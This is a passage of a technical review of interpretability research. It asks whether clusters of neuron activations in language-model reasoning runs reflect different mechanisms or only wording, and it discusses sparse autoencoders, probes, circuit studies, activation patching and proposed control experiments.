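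The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction per feature, and it adds up the directions of the features that remain, each multiplied by its score, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Both $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all these numbers over many examples to reduce the squared error

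$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

This formula has no term for reasoning, so training favours whatever directions reconstruct the activations best. If the difference between equations and prose accounts for more of the variation in activations than the difference between two methods, features for equations and prose will reduce the error more than features for the methods.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used unusually small autoencoders to sort sentences by their role in reasoning. They averaged the activations over each sentence and allowed only 5 to 50 features, of which three could be active at once. Each feature then works roughly like a cluster of sentences. For each model, they trained the autoencoders on 430,122 sentences from solutions to 12,102 questions. A language model gave the clusters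 names such as "Applying Known Formulas" and "Stating Intermediate Results".

Averaging over a sentence reduces the effect of single words, but it doesn't remove the effect of wording. The language model that named the clusters was told to look for common linguistic patterns and to mention specific phrases. When a human named 15 clusters independently, eight names matched the model's, six matched in part and one didn't match. In the partial matches, the human tended to name the subject matter, such as calculating physical properties, while the model named a reasoning function. The same sentences supported both readings, so the names alone don't establish that the clusters represent reasoning functions.

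Venhoff and colleagues trained one autoencoder five times with different random seeds and matched 93.3% of its features between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. They counted two features as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7. But they report that different features within one autoencoder usually had cosine similarities near 1.0. If this was true of the autoencoder they retrained, features with different roles could also have counted as matches.

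Zhao, Shankarampeta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal CoT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation*, clustered single tokens instead of sentences. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features for each of three small MiniCPM models and grouped the tokens' feature lists by k-means. They then counted how often a token in cluster $i$ comes directly before a token in cluster $j$ in a collection of mathematics solutions, and used this count as the weight of the link from $i$ to $j$ in a graph. A text scores highly if its tokens follow common transitions between clusters.

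In one 2-billion-parameter model, the average score per token was 74.0 for grade-school mathematics, 43.5 for programming problems and 5.3 for Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues interpret the higher scores as alignment with established reasoning patterns. But the graph would also give high scores to text in which digits often follow plus signs, whether or not the sums make sense. A table of how often one token follows another would probably also rank mathematics above Wikipedia. Without a comparison against such a table, the scores don't show that the features capture anything beyond wording.

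Ait Hou and Hwa found that features still reflect word form. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18% and 36% of the features active for a test word responded about equally to both senses of the word, depending on the layer and autoencoder. Making the GPT-2 dictionary four times larger hardly changed these percentages.

Some of these features may not represent a word form. One of them behaved this way for 232 different words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it is far too general to identify any particular word. The range of 18% to 36% is better understood as the share of features that do not distinguish the two senses.

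### Do reasoning features survive without reasoning?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests features that seem to respond to reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text. This comparison can mislead because worked solutions also contain many more words such as "wait", "but" and "let".

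Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason why sparse methods may favour these words. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation has two parts: a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", and a varied part spread over many other directions. Some autoencoders limit the number of active features by adding a penalty proportional to their total activation. If the feature directions are at right angles and have length 1, the best feature activations $z$ under a penalty of strength $\lambda$ are found by reducing the size of every coordinate by $\lambda/2$, or setting it to zero if it was smaller than that.

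Suppose the cue has strength 1 and the varied part has a total strength of about 1, spread over 100 directions, so each coordinate is typically about 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the reduction is 0.2. The cue survives at strength 0.8, while about 95% of the other coordinates become zero. This shows how a single stable word could survive while more complicated information disappears. The model assumes a fixed dictionary, so it doesn't show what a real autoencoder will learn.

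The experiments covered 22 combinations of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. In each, the researchers ranked the features by how differently they responded to reasoning text and general web text, using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. For each of the top 100 features, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly. They then inserted a few of these into web text, for example three single tokens or one three-token phrase, and measured how much the feature's activation rose.

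Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the features responded to the inserted words. This range includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$, where the activations with and without the inserted words mostly overlap. In the three main models, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects, with $d$ of at least 0.8. A few words alone can therefore activate many of the features.

For 248 of the features that had not responded, Ma and colleagues prompted Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature detected and write two kinds of counterexamples. Texts without reasoning had to activate the feature to at least half of its highest activation on the original reasoning texts. Paraphrases of reasoning texts had to keep the meaning but hold activation below 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's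 break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

This test is demanding, and the study includes no feature already known to represent reasoning, so it is unclear whether any feature would pass. Gemini was also searching for paraphrases that suppressed the feature, so its success doesn't show how often an ordinary paraphrase would suppress it.

Ma and colleagues point out that the conclusion also applies only to single features. Information about reasoning could be spread over many features, and SliceGraph might still detect such a pattern because it compares sets of hundreds of neurons. The study does rule out the assumption that switching from neurons to features would by itself solve the wording problem.

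### When format and reasoning coincide

Even perfect classification can have a trivial explanation. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 tasks to Qwen3-14B. The tasks called for deduction, generalising from examples, or choosing the best explanation. A probe of the hidden states at layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

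But each kind of task came from a different benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout. The researchers fitted a regression to predict the hidden states from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted these predictions from the hidden states and retrained the probe on what was left. Its accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance.

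Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only the format. This result is less decisive than it looks, because each benchmark corresponded to exactly one kind of reasoning, and vice versa. Subtracting the average state for each benchmark therefore also subtracts the average state for each kind of reasoning, so a linear probe would fall to about chance even if the original states perfectly represented the kind of reasoning. They acknowledge that their procedure may remove genuine signal. The probe also used the state at the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning.

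All the runs in a SliceGraph cell start from the same question, so differences between benchmarks can't explain the route families. But wording and strategy can still go together within a cell. If every run that uses the formula writes equations and every run that uses pairing writes prose, subtracting the effect of equations will also subtract the difference in strategy. Statistics can't separate the two in that case, so an experimenter has to change the wording while keeping the strategy the same.

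### Controls for wording

**Token overlap.** The easiest control is a graph of shared tokens or phrases, which needs no new recordings. The adjusted Rand index would measure how well the token families match the neuron families. It would be a better comparison than the overall cross-family rate, which could be the same for both graphs even if they separate different pairs. Chen and colleagues' cosine-similarity version uses the same neurons as the original, so it could show how much agreement to expect from a minor change of method.

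If the token and neuron families match closely, the neuron sets add little information beyond the text. The families could still be meaningful, since different methods often need different words. The 77 annotated pairs of runs could help test whether the neuron families capture more than wording. If they do, then among pairs with similar token overlap, those in the same neuron family should share a strategy more often than those in different families. With only 77 pairs, a small difference would be hard to detect.

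A language model could paraphrase each correct run while keeping its steps, their order and all intermediate results. The original model would then process the paraphrase after the same question, producing a new recording of its activations without sampling a new run. This method holds the solution fixed, unlike the paraphrased prompts in Goudarzi and colleagues' study.

A researcher could compare a run with its paraphrase by building the blocks from the other 63 runs and assigning both versions to them, as in the held-out test. If the two versions' block assignments differ about as much as those of process isomers, wording alone could produce the route families. If the assignments are nearly identical, the families must reflect something other than wording. Paraphrasing also changes the text's length, so the comparison needs a second replay that keeps the original words but moves the slice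 boundaries.

Replays would also make it possible to calculate the lexical ratio for whole slices. Researchers would need four kinds of pair, with the same or different wording and the same or different reasoning step. Suppose the average Jaccard similarities were:

| | Same step | Different step |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar wording** | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| **Different wording** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The ratio would be (0.45 − 0.50)/(0.60 − 0.35) = −0.2, so a shared step would matter more than shared wording. A positive ratio would mean that shared wording matters more. In either case, the test would measure the problem in the setting where SliceGraph is used, which the study of single words could not do.

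Replaying the runs in translation changes nearly all the words but keeps the numbers and equations. The test should translate every correct run in a cell, build a separate graph from the translations, and check whether the same pairs of runs still fall into the same families. Comparing an English run directly with its Chinese translation would be misleading, because some neurons respond to the language or script, as Verma and colleagues found.

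A literal translation can preserve differences in style, such as longer explanations in some runs. The translator could therefore use a fixed vocabulary and write every calculation in the same form. If the clusters still appeared, they would be hard to explain by word choice, although they could still reflect differences in length or the amount of checking.

Every activation key includes the neuron's layer, so researchers can filter the existing recordings and rebuild the graph from later layers only. But in Ait Hou and Hwa's results, the influence of word form doesn't decline steadily across layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, the lexical ratio falls from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.26 at layer 10, rises to 0.48 at layer 20 and falls again to 0.26 at layer 39. In the final layers of the models they tested, activations also became more similar in all four conditions, possibly because the models were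 preparing to choose an output word.

Jeong and colleagues found that reasoning operations were easiest to distinguish in the middle layers, so a single cut-off could discard the most useful layers. Repeating the analysis for several bands of layers would be more informative. SliceGraph selects neurons without a quota for each layer, so a full test would need new recordings that keep the same number of neurons from every layer.

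## Whether different activation routes are different mechanisms

Two runs can activate different neurons and still compute the answer in the same way, because some active neurons have no effect on the answer and others can substitute for one another. Only an intervention inside the model can show whether the route families differ in mechanism.

### Copying a state from one run into another

The usual method is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on a source text and saves an internal state, such as the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $s$. The experimenter then runs it on a target text, overwrites the state at position $t$ with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers continue as usual:

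$$h^{\text{target}}_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h^{\text{source}}_{\ell,s}$$

Suppose the source text adds the numbers from 1 to 30, which gives 465, and the target text adds those from 1 to 20, which gives 210. If the patched model writes 465, the copied state contained information that determines the answer, and the target run could use it. If the model still writes 210, either the state lacked this information or other parts of the model overrode it.

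Patching can test whether a state in a working run is necessary by replacing it with the state from a damaged run. Patching in the other direction tests whether the working run's state is sufficient to restore the answer in the damaged run.

SliceGraph includes no such test. It recorded which neurons were active but never changed an activation, so its route families differ in activity and may or may not be different mechanisms. The closest evidence comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that can perform a task mostly by itself. The components are MLPs and attention heads (the separate units within an attention block). A connection, or edge, links two components when the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream.

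### Circuits that look different and work alike

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether structurally different circuits compute different things. They used a copying task in which each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The rule stayed the same across five conditions. Four drew their words from different bands of frequency in the training data, and the fifth, a control, mixed the bands. The researchers extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for 75 circuits in total.

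Their extraction method tests the edges one at a time. It replaces each edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which the repeated words are random, and discards the edge if the output barely changes.

The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared more edges than two from different bands, although the gap in Jaccard similarity was only 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger. In the largest model, only about 15% of the edges appeared in all five conditions.

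The researchers then checked whether the edges found in only one condition were useful only there. They added these edges to the ones common to all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy on each condition. If $\Delta_b$ is the gain on the edges' own condition $b$ and $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ is the gain on another condition $b'$, the transfer efficiency is

$$\mathrm{TE}_b = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{b' \neq b}\Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}.$$

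An efficiency of 100% means that the edges help equally in all conditions. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own condition and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Efficiency ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models, so edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

In the models above 70 million parameters, a shared core of edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A stricter core, with only the edges common to all five, recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, and the lowest figure came from the largest model.

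Much of the variation between circuits was noise. When the researchers repeated the extraction with new words from the same band, only 21% to 27% of the largest model's edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet each circuit performed about as well on the other extractions' test data as on its own. SliceGraph's grouping into families also changed considerably in the held-out test.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also patched states directly by copying the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. They then checked whether the model produced the source prompt's target word. In the models above 70 million parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. This is weaker evidence than the transfer test because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the state may already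 contain the word the model is about to write. The swaps show that the bands represent the result in the same format, but they show less about how the model found it.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable, either. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

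A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have found one, so the researchers built a task with two rules, selected by a cue at the start of each prompt. Under one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and use a table memorised in training. They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of the seven, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, and disabling the MLPs there damaged only the memorised rule.

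The circuit tests detected the difference in all six models. Jaccard similarity was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that depend on different types of component, but they may be less sensitive to subtler differences in a large pretrained model.

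### Variants of one task that need different circuits

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found less uniformity. They studied GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks. One asks the model to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Another lists objects in boxes and asks what one of the boxes contains. They wrote variants of each task that kept the same rule but changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant.

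They scored a circuit $C$ by how much of the full model's preference for the right answer it reproduced:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disrupted. A circuit that scores 1 matches the full model. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

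The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants and checked whether each circuit worked on the other variant:

| Which circuits transferred | Pairs | Median Jaccard similarity of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 7 | 0.45 |

The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. None occurred in the arithmetic task or the sequence-completion task, which resembles the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs plus something more. The researchers also counted any loss larger than measurement noise as a failure, so some failures may be small.

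Edge overlap hardly predicted transfer. Pairs with one-way transfer had almost the same median similarity as pairs with two-way transfer. In the copying study, circuits from different bands in the largest model had an average similarity of 0.37 and still mostly transferred, whereas the pairs here that failed in both directions had a median of 0.45. The models and extraction methods differ, but these figures give no reason to expect a general threshold below which two circuits count as separate mechanisms.

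A shared circuit can still contain several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and box questions equally, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, whereas the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The mixed circuit had combined parts of the circuits for both tasks. The majority core in the copying study could also combine several mechanisms, so the transfer of edges found in a single condition is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism in that study.

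Rai and colleagues also tried a procedure similar to SliceGraph's. They grouped examples by estimates of how much each edge affected the answer, without using the variant labels, then tested the groups by finding a circuit for each. These estimates should be closer to mechanism than a list of active neurons. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the groups mostly separated the variants, but their circuits showed a clear division in only four cases and a weaker one in another. Random groups produced a division in two cases. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Even groups based on estimated effects therefore need a causal test before anyone treats them as mechanisms.

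### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the same task. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could perform the task with all edges outside it set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. On the sentences about Mary and John, they found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both scored the right name higher every time, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

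The researchers conclude that one model can support a task through several distinct mechanisms, all present in normal operation. If so, a single run might use more than one circuit at once, each sufficient to produce the answer, and there would be no single mechanism behind that answer.

Some of their other results suggest that the circuits have more in common than 4.1% implies. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit from the full model leaves 93% of the other circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial or the rest of the model interferes with what remains. The researchers also tested keeping only the edges common to many circuits for this task. Accuracy was still over 90% with only 11 edges, and 86.7% with only three of those.

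The researchers argue that even these three edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect, although removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. They found circuits that worked without any of the three when they searched separately for each of the two orders of the names, but they could not find a good circuit without them for both orders together.

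Jaccard similarity weights all edges equally, so circuits with very low overlap can still depend on the same few crucial edges. SliceGraph has the same weakness because it counts every neuron in a slice's set equally.

A circuit can also do a task in isolation without the full model relying on it. A search through an enormous number of subsets of edges may find some that produce the right name even though the model doesn't normally use them that way. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* makes this plausible by showing theoretically that many different subsets can add up to nearly the same output.

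All three studies use short prompts that the model answers almost immediately. SliceGraph's runs are typically thousands of tokens long, and the model does a new computation for each token. Two runs could use the same mechanisms for multiplication and for checking a result, but apply them in a different order or to different quantities. They would then differ in strategy but not in how the model carries out any step. We can't tell from the circuit studies which kind of difference the route families reflect.

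### Patching states from chains of thought

In *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Plaat and van Stein made an early attempt to apply patching to reasoning. They gave Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B grade-school word problems, either alone or after three worked examples. They then broke the residual stream at layer 2 into sparse autoencoder features and copied some of these from the run with examples into the run without them.

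This made the correct answer more probable in the 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter model. The researchers called this difference a "scale threshold" in the preprint and a "clear contrast for these two scales" in the published abstract. The later wording is the strongest claim that results from two models can support.

The experiment provides little evidence about reasoning runs. The researchers recorded the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any working, so the copied features could reflect the examples' format. Randomly chosen features also often worked better than those that differed most between the prompts. The researchers suggest that the useful information is widely distributed. Another possible explanation is that they trained separate autoencoders for the two formats. If they encoded each prompt with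 its own autoencoder, features with the same number would have no particular relation to each other.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B solve questions from 25 tasks step by step and saved the state at every generated token. They then prompted each model to answer the same question directly and replaced the last state of that prompt with one of the saved states. On average, 17% of the saved states led Llama to the right answer, and 28% led Qwen to it.

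For each question, the researchers also averaged the states that had worked, subtracted half the average of the states that had failed, and turned the direct prompt's state towards the result. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77%.

These gains depended on knowing the correct answers, which the researchers used to decide which states had worked. On a yes-or-no question, selecting the states that produce "yes" may do little more than bias the model toward "yes". The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way, because few states would produce the right number by luck. On grade-school word problems, the patched Llama wrote about 39 tokens of working, compared with 179 when it reasoned as usual, and was about as accurate.

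When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all questions in a task, the improvement disappeared. The useful content was therefore specific to each question, and could include intermediate results, a plan for the calculation, or the answer itself. If states from two route families both led the model to answer 210 to a direct prompt, we would know that both contained enough information to produce 210, but not that the model had computed it in the same way.

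### Does the written reasoning carry the answer?

Comparing the routes of two runs assumes that the written working contributes to the answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct answers at least come with valid working. They trained small GPT-2-style models on synthetic word problems in which software can check every step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations and always came with valid working.

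On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with invalid working. With 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). About half of the invalid solutions had correct arithmetic and no undefined quantities. The software found their errors, such as a step that used the wrong quantity, only by comparing the steps with the problem.

Some of these answers were probably lucky, since all arithmetic was modulo 23 and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. The 31.6% also comes from 124-million-parameter models on problems longer than any they had trained on, so it isn't an estimate for SliceGraph's models. But SliceGraph checks only each run's final answer, so some runs in a family may not contain a derivation of the answer.

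Invalid working can still help a model. Puduppully and colleagues trained another version on solutions in which they scrambled the words in the first 30% of the sentences. It scored 74.9% on problems with 15 operations, even though none of its solutions passed the checks. A version trained to answer without any working scored 24.7%. A reader could not have identified the method in the scrambled part, although the tokens evidently helped the model compute. The researchers note that they did not measure whether the working reflects the model's internal computation.

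Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured the effect of the text more directly. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, replaced one step with a false one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They then checked whether the error carried through to the final answer:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Error carried through |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
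| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers used different kinds of false step on GSM8K than on the other two benchmarks, but further tests suggest that difficulty matters more than the kind of false step. Changed numbers carried through 64.5% of the time in the hard arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, while false statements in words carried through only 6.5% of the time on GSM8K. The 40.9% figure may be too high, because human annotators judged that in 40% of one group of these cases the model had not used the false step and its error had another cause.

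A model that ignores one false step may still depend on the rest of its working. If someone changes "10 × 21 = 210" to "10 × 21 = 310", the model can recompute the product from the 10 and the 21. Jia and Mu also found that errors carried through less often in a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning. SliceGraph's DeepSeek and Thinking models might recover from errors in the same way, although its competition problems are much harder than GSM8K. Any patching experiment on their runs has to allow for this, because an unchanged answer could mean that the model corrected the altered value.

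### The missing swap experiment

To test whether runs share a mechanism, an experimenter can copy states between runs of the same family and between runs of different families, but the source run needs a changed value that the experimenter can trace. All the correct runs in a cell have the same answer, so copying a state from one run that leads to 210 into another will probably leave the answer at 210 whether or not the two runs share a mechanism.

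The experimenter would first choose pairs of runs that SliceGraph keeps in the same family, or keeps in different families, when it repeats the clustering on other samples, and then find steps where both runs use the same quantity for the same purpose. For the sum from 1 to 20, the pairing run and the prose run both multiply 10 by 21, so they have a matching step. The formula run multiplies 20 by 21 and halves the result, so a swap at the multiplication would compare different operations. If two runs have no matching steps, they differ in strategy, and swaps can't show whether they also differ in mechanism.

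The experimenter changes 21 to 22 in the source run and lets the model continue. Only cases where the model then writes 220 are usable, because in the others it corrected or ignored the change.

The experimenter copies the state at the altered 22 onto the position of the 21 in an unaltered target run and lets the run continue. The target run's text still contains 21, so a product of 220 would mean the model used the copied state. The experimenter should record both the next result and the final answer, because the model may write 220 and correct it later.

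The swap needs repeating at every layer, but only the middle layers are informative. In the earliest layers, it is nearly the same as changing a digit in the text, so it should work between almost any two runs. In the last layers, it comes too late for later positions to use the swapped values.

**Compare with a control.** A copied state might transfer the number 22 without transferring anything about its role in the calculation. The control is therefore a state from an unrelated mention of 22, such as a problem number. If $S_{\text{within}}$, $S_{\text{cross}}$ and $S_{\text{control}}$ are the success rates for swaps within a family, between families and from unrelated mentions, the relative transfer is

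$$R = \frac{S_{\text{cross}} - S_{\text{control}}}{S_{\text{within}} - S_{\text{control}}}.$$

With success rates of 80% for swaps within families, 76% for swaps between them and 20% for the control, $R$ is 0.56/0.60, or 0.93, so the state is almost interchangeable between families. If only 26% of the swaps between families worked, $R$ would be 0.10. If the control worked as well as swaps within a family, the test would provide no evidence about mechanism.

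Pairs within families should be as similar in wording as pairs between families. Otherwise, a low $R$ might only reflect a difference in wording, such as one run writing "21" and the other writing "twenty-one".

Swaps test whether two runs can use each other's states, but different neurons could produce interchangeable states. The experimenter therefore also needs to disable the neurons that distinguish the families, which are those often active in family A but rarely in family B, and those with the reverse pattern. To disable them during a run, the software would set each group to its average activation at comparable steps in other runs. As a control, it would do the same to neurons that don't distinguish the families but are equally active and in the same layers.

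Experimenters should disable the neurons in groups, because a model can often compensate for losing one component. In the three-edge example from *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, losing one edge had little effect, but losing two caused severe damage. The timing also matters, because if family A's neurons are disabled from the first token, the model may produce more family B runs and remain just as accurate. That would suggest that the neurons influence the choice of route. Disabling them only after a run's method is fixed tests whether they help carry it out.

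The two parts of the experiment could combine in several ways:

| Swaps between families | Disabling each family's neurons | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Work as well as swaps within families | Has no more effect than the control | One mechanism at the tested steps, with differences in wording or incidental activity |
| Work as well as swaps within families | Damages mainly that family | Different neurons compute the value, but the families store and use it in the same way |
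| Mostly fail, while swaps within families work | Damages mainly that family | Several mechanisms |
| Mostly fail, while swaps within families work | Has no more effect than the control | Different internal formats, or backup components that hide the damage |
| Fail both within and between families | Any result | The steps are badly matched, or the model doesn't rely on the copied state |

Before running this experiment on SliceGraph's families, the experimenter should try it on known cases. Paraphrases of a single run should behave like one mechanism, while small models trained on the cued task, with its copying rule and memorised rule, should behave like two. If the experiment distinguishes these cases, it could also separate pairs of families that share a strategy from pairs that don't. High relative transfer in the 11 cross-family pairs that annotator A judged to share a strategy would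 be the clearest sign that SliceGraph had split one mechanism into several families.
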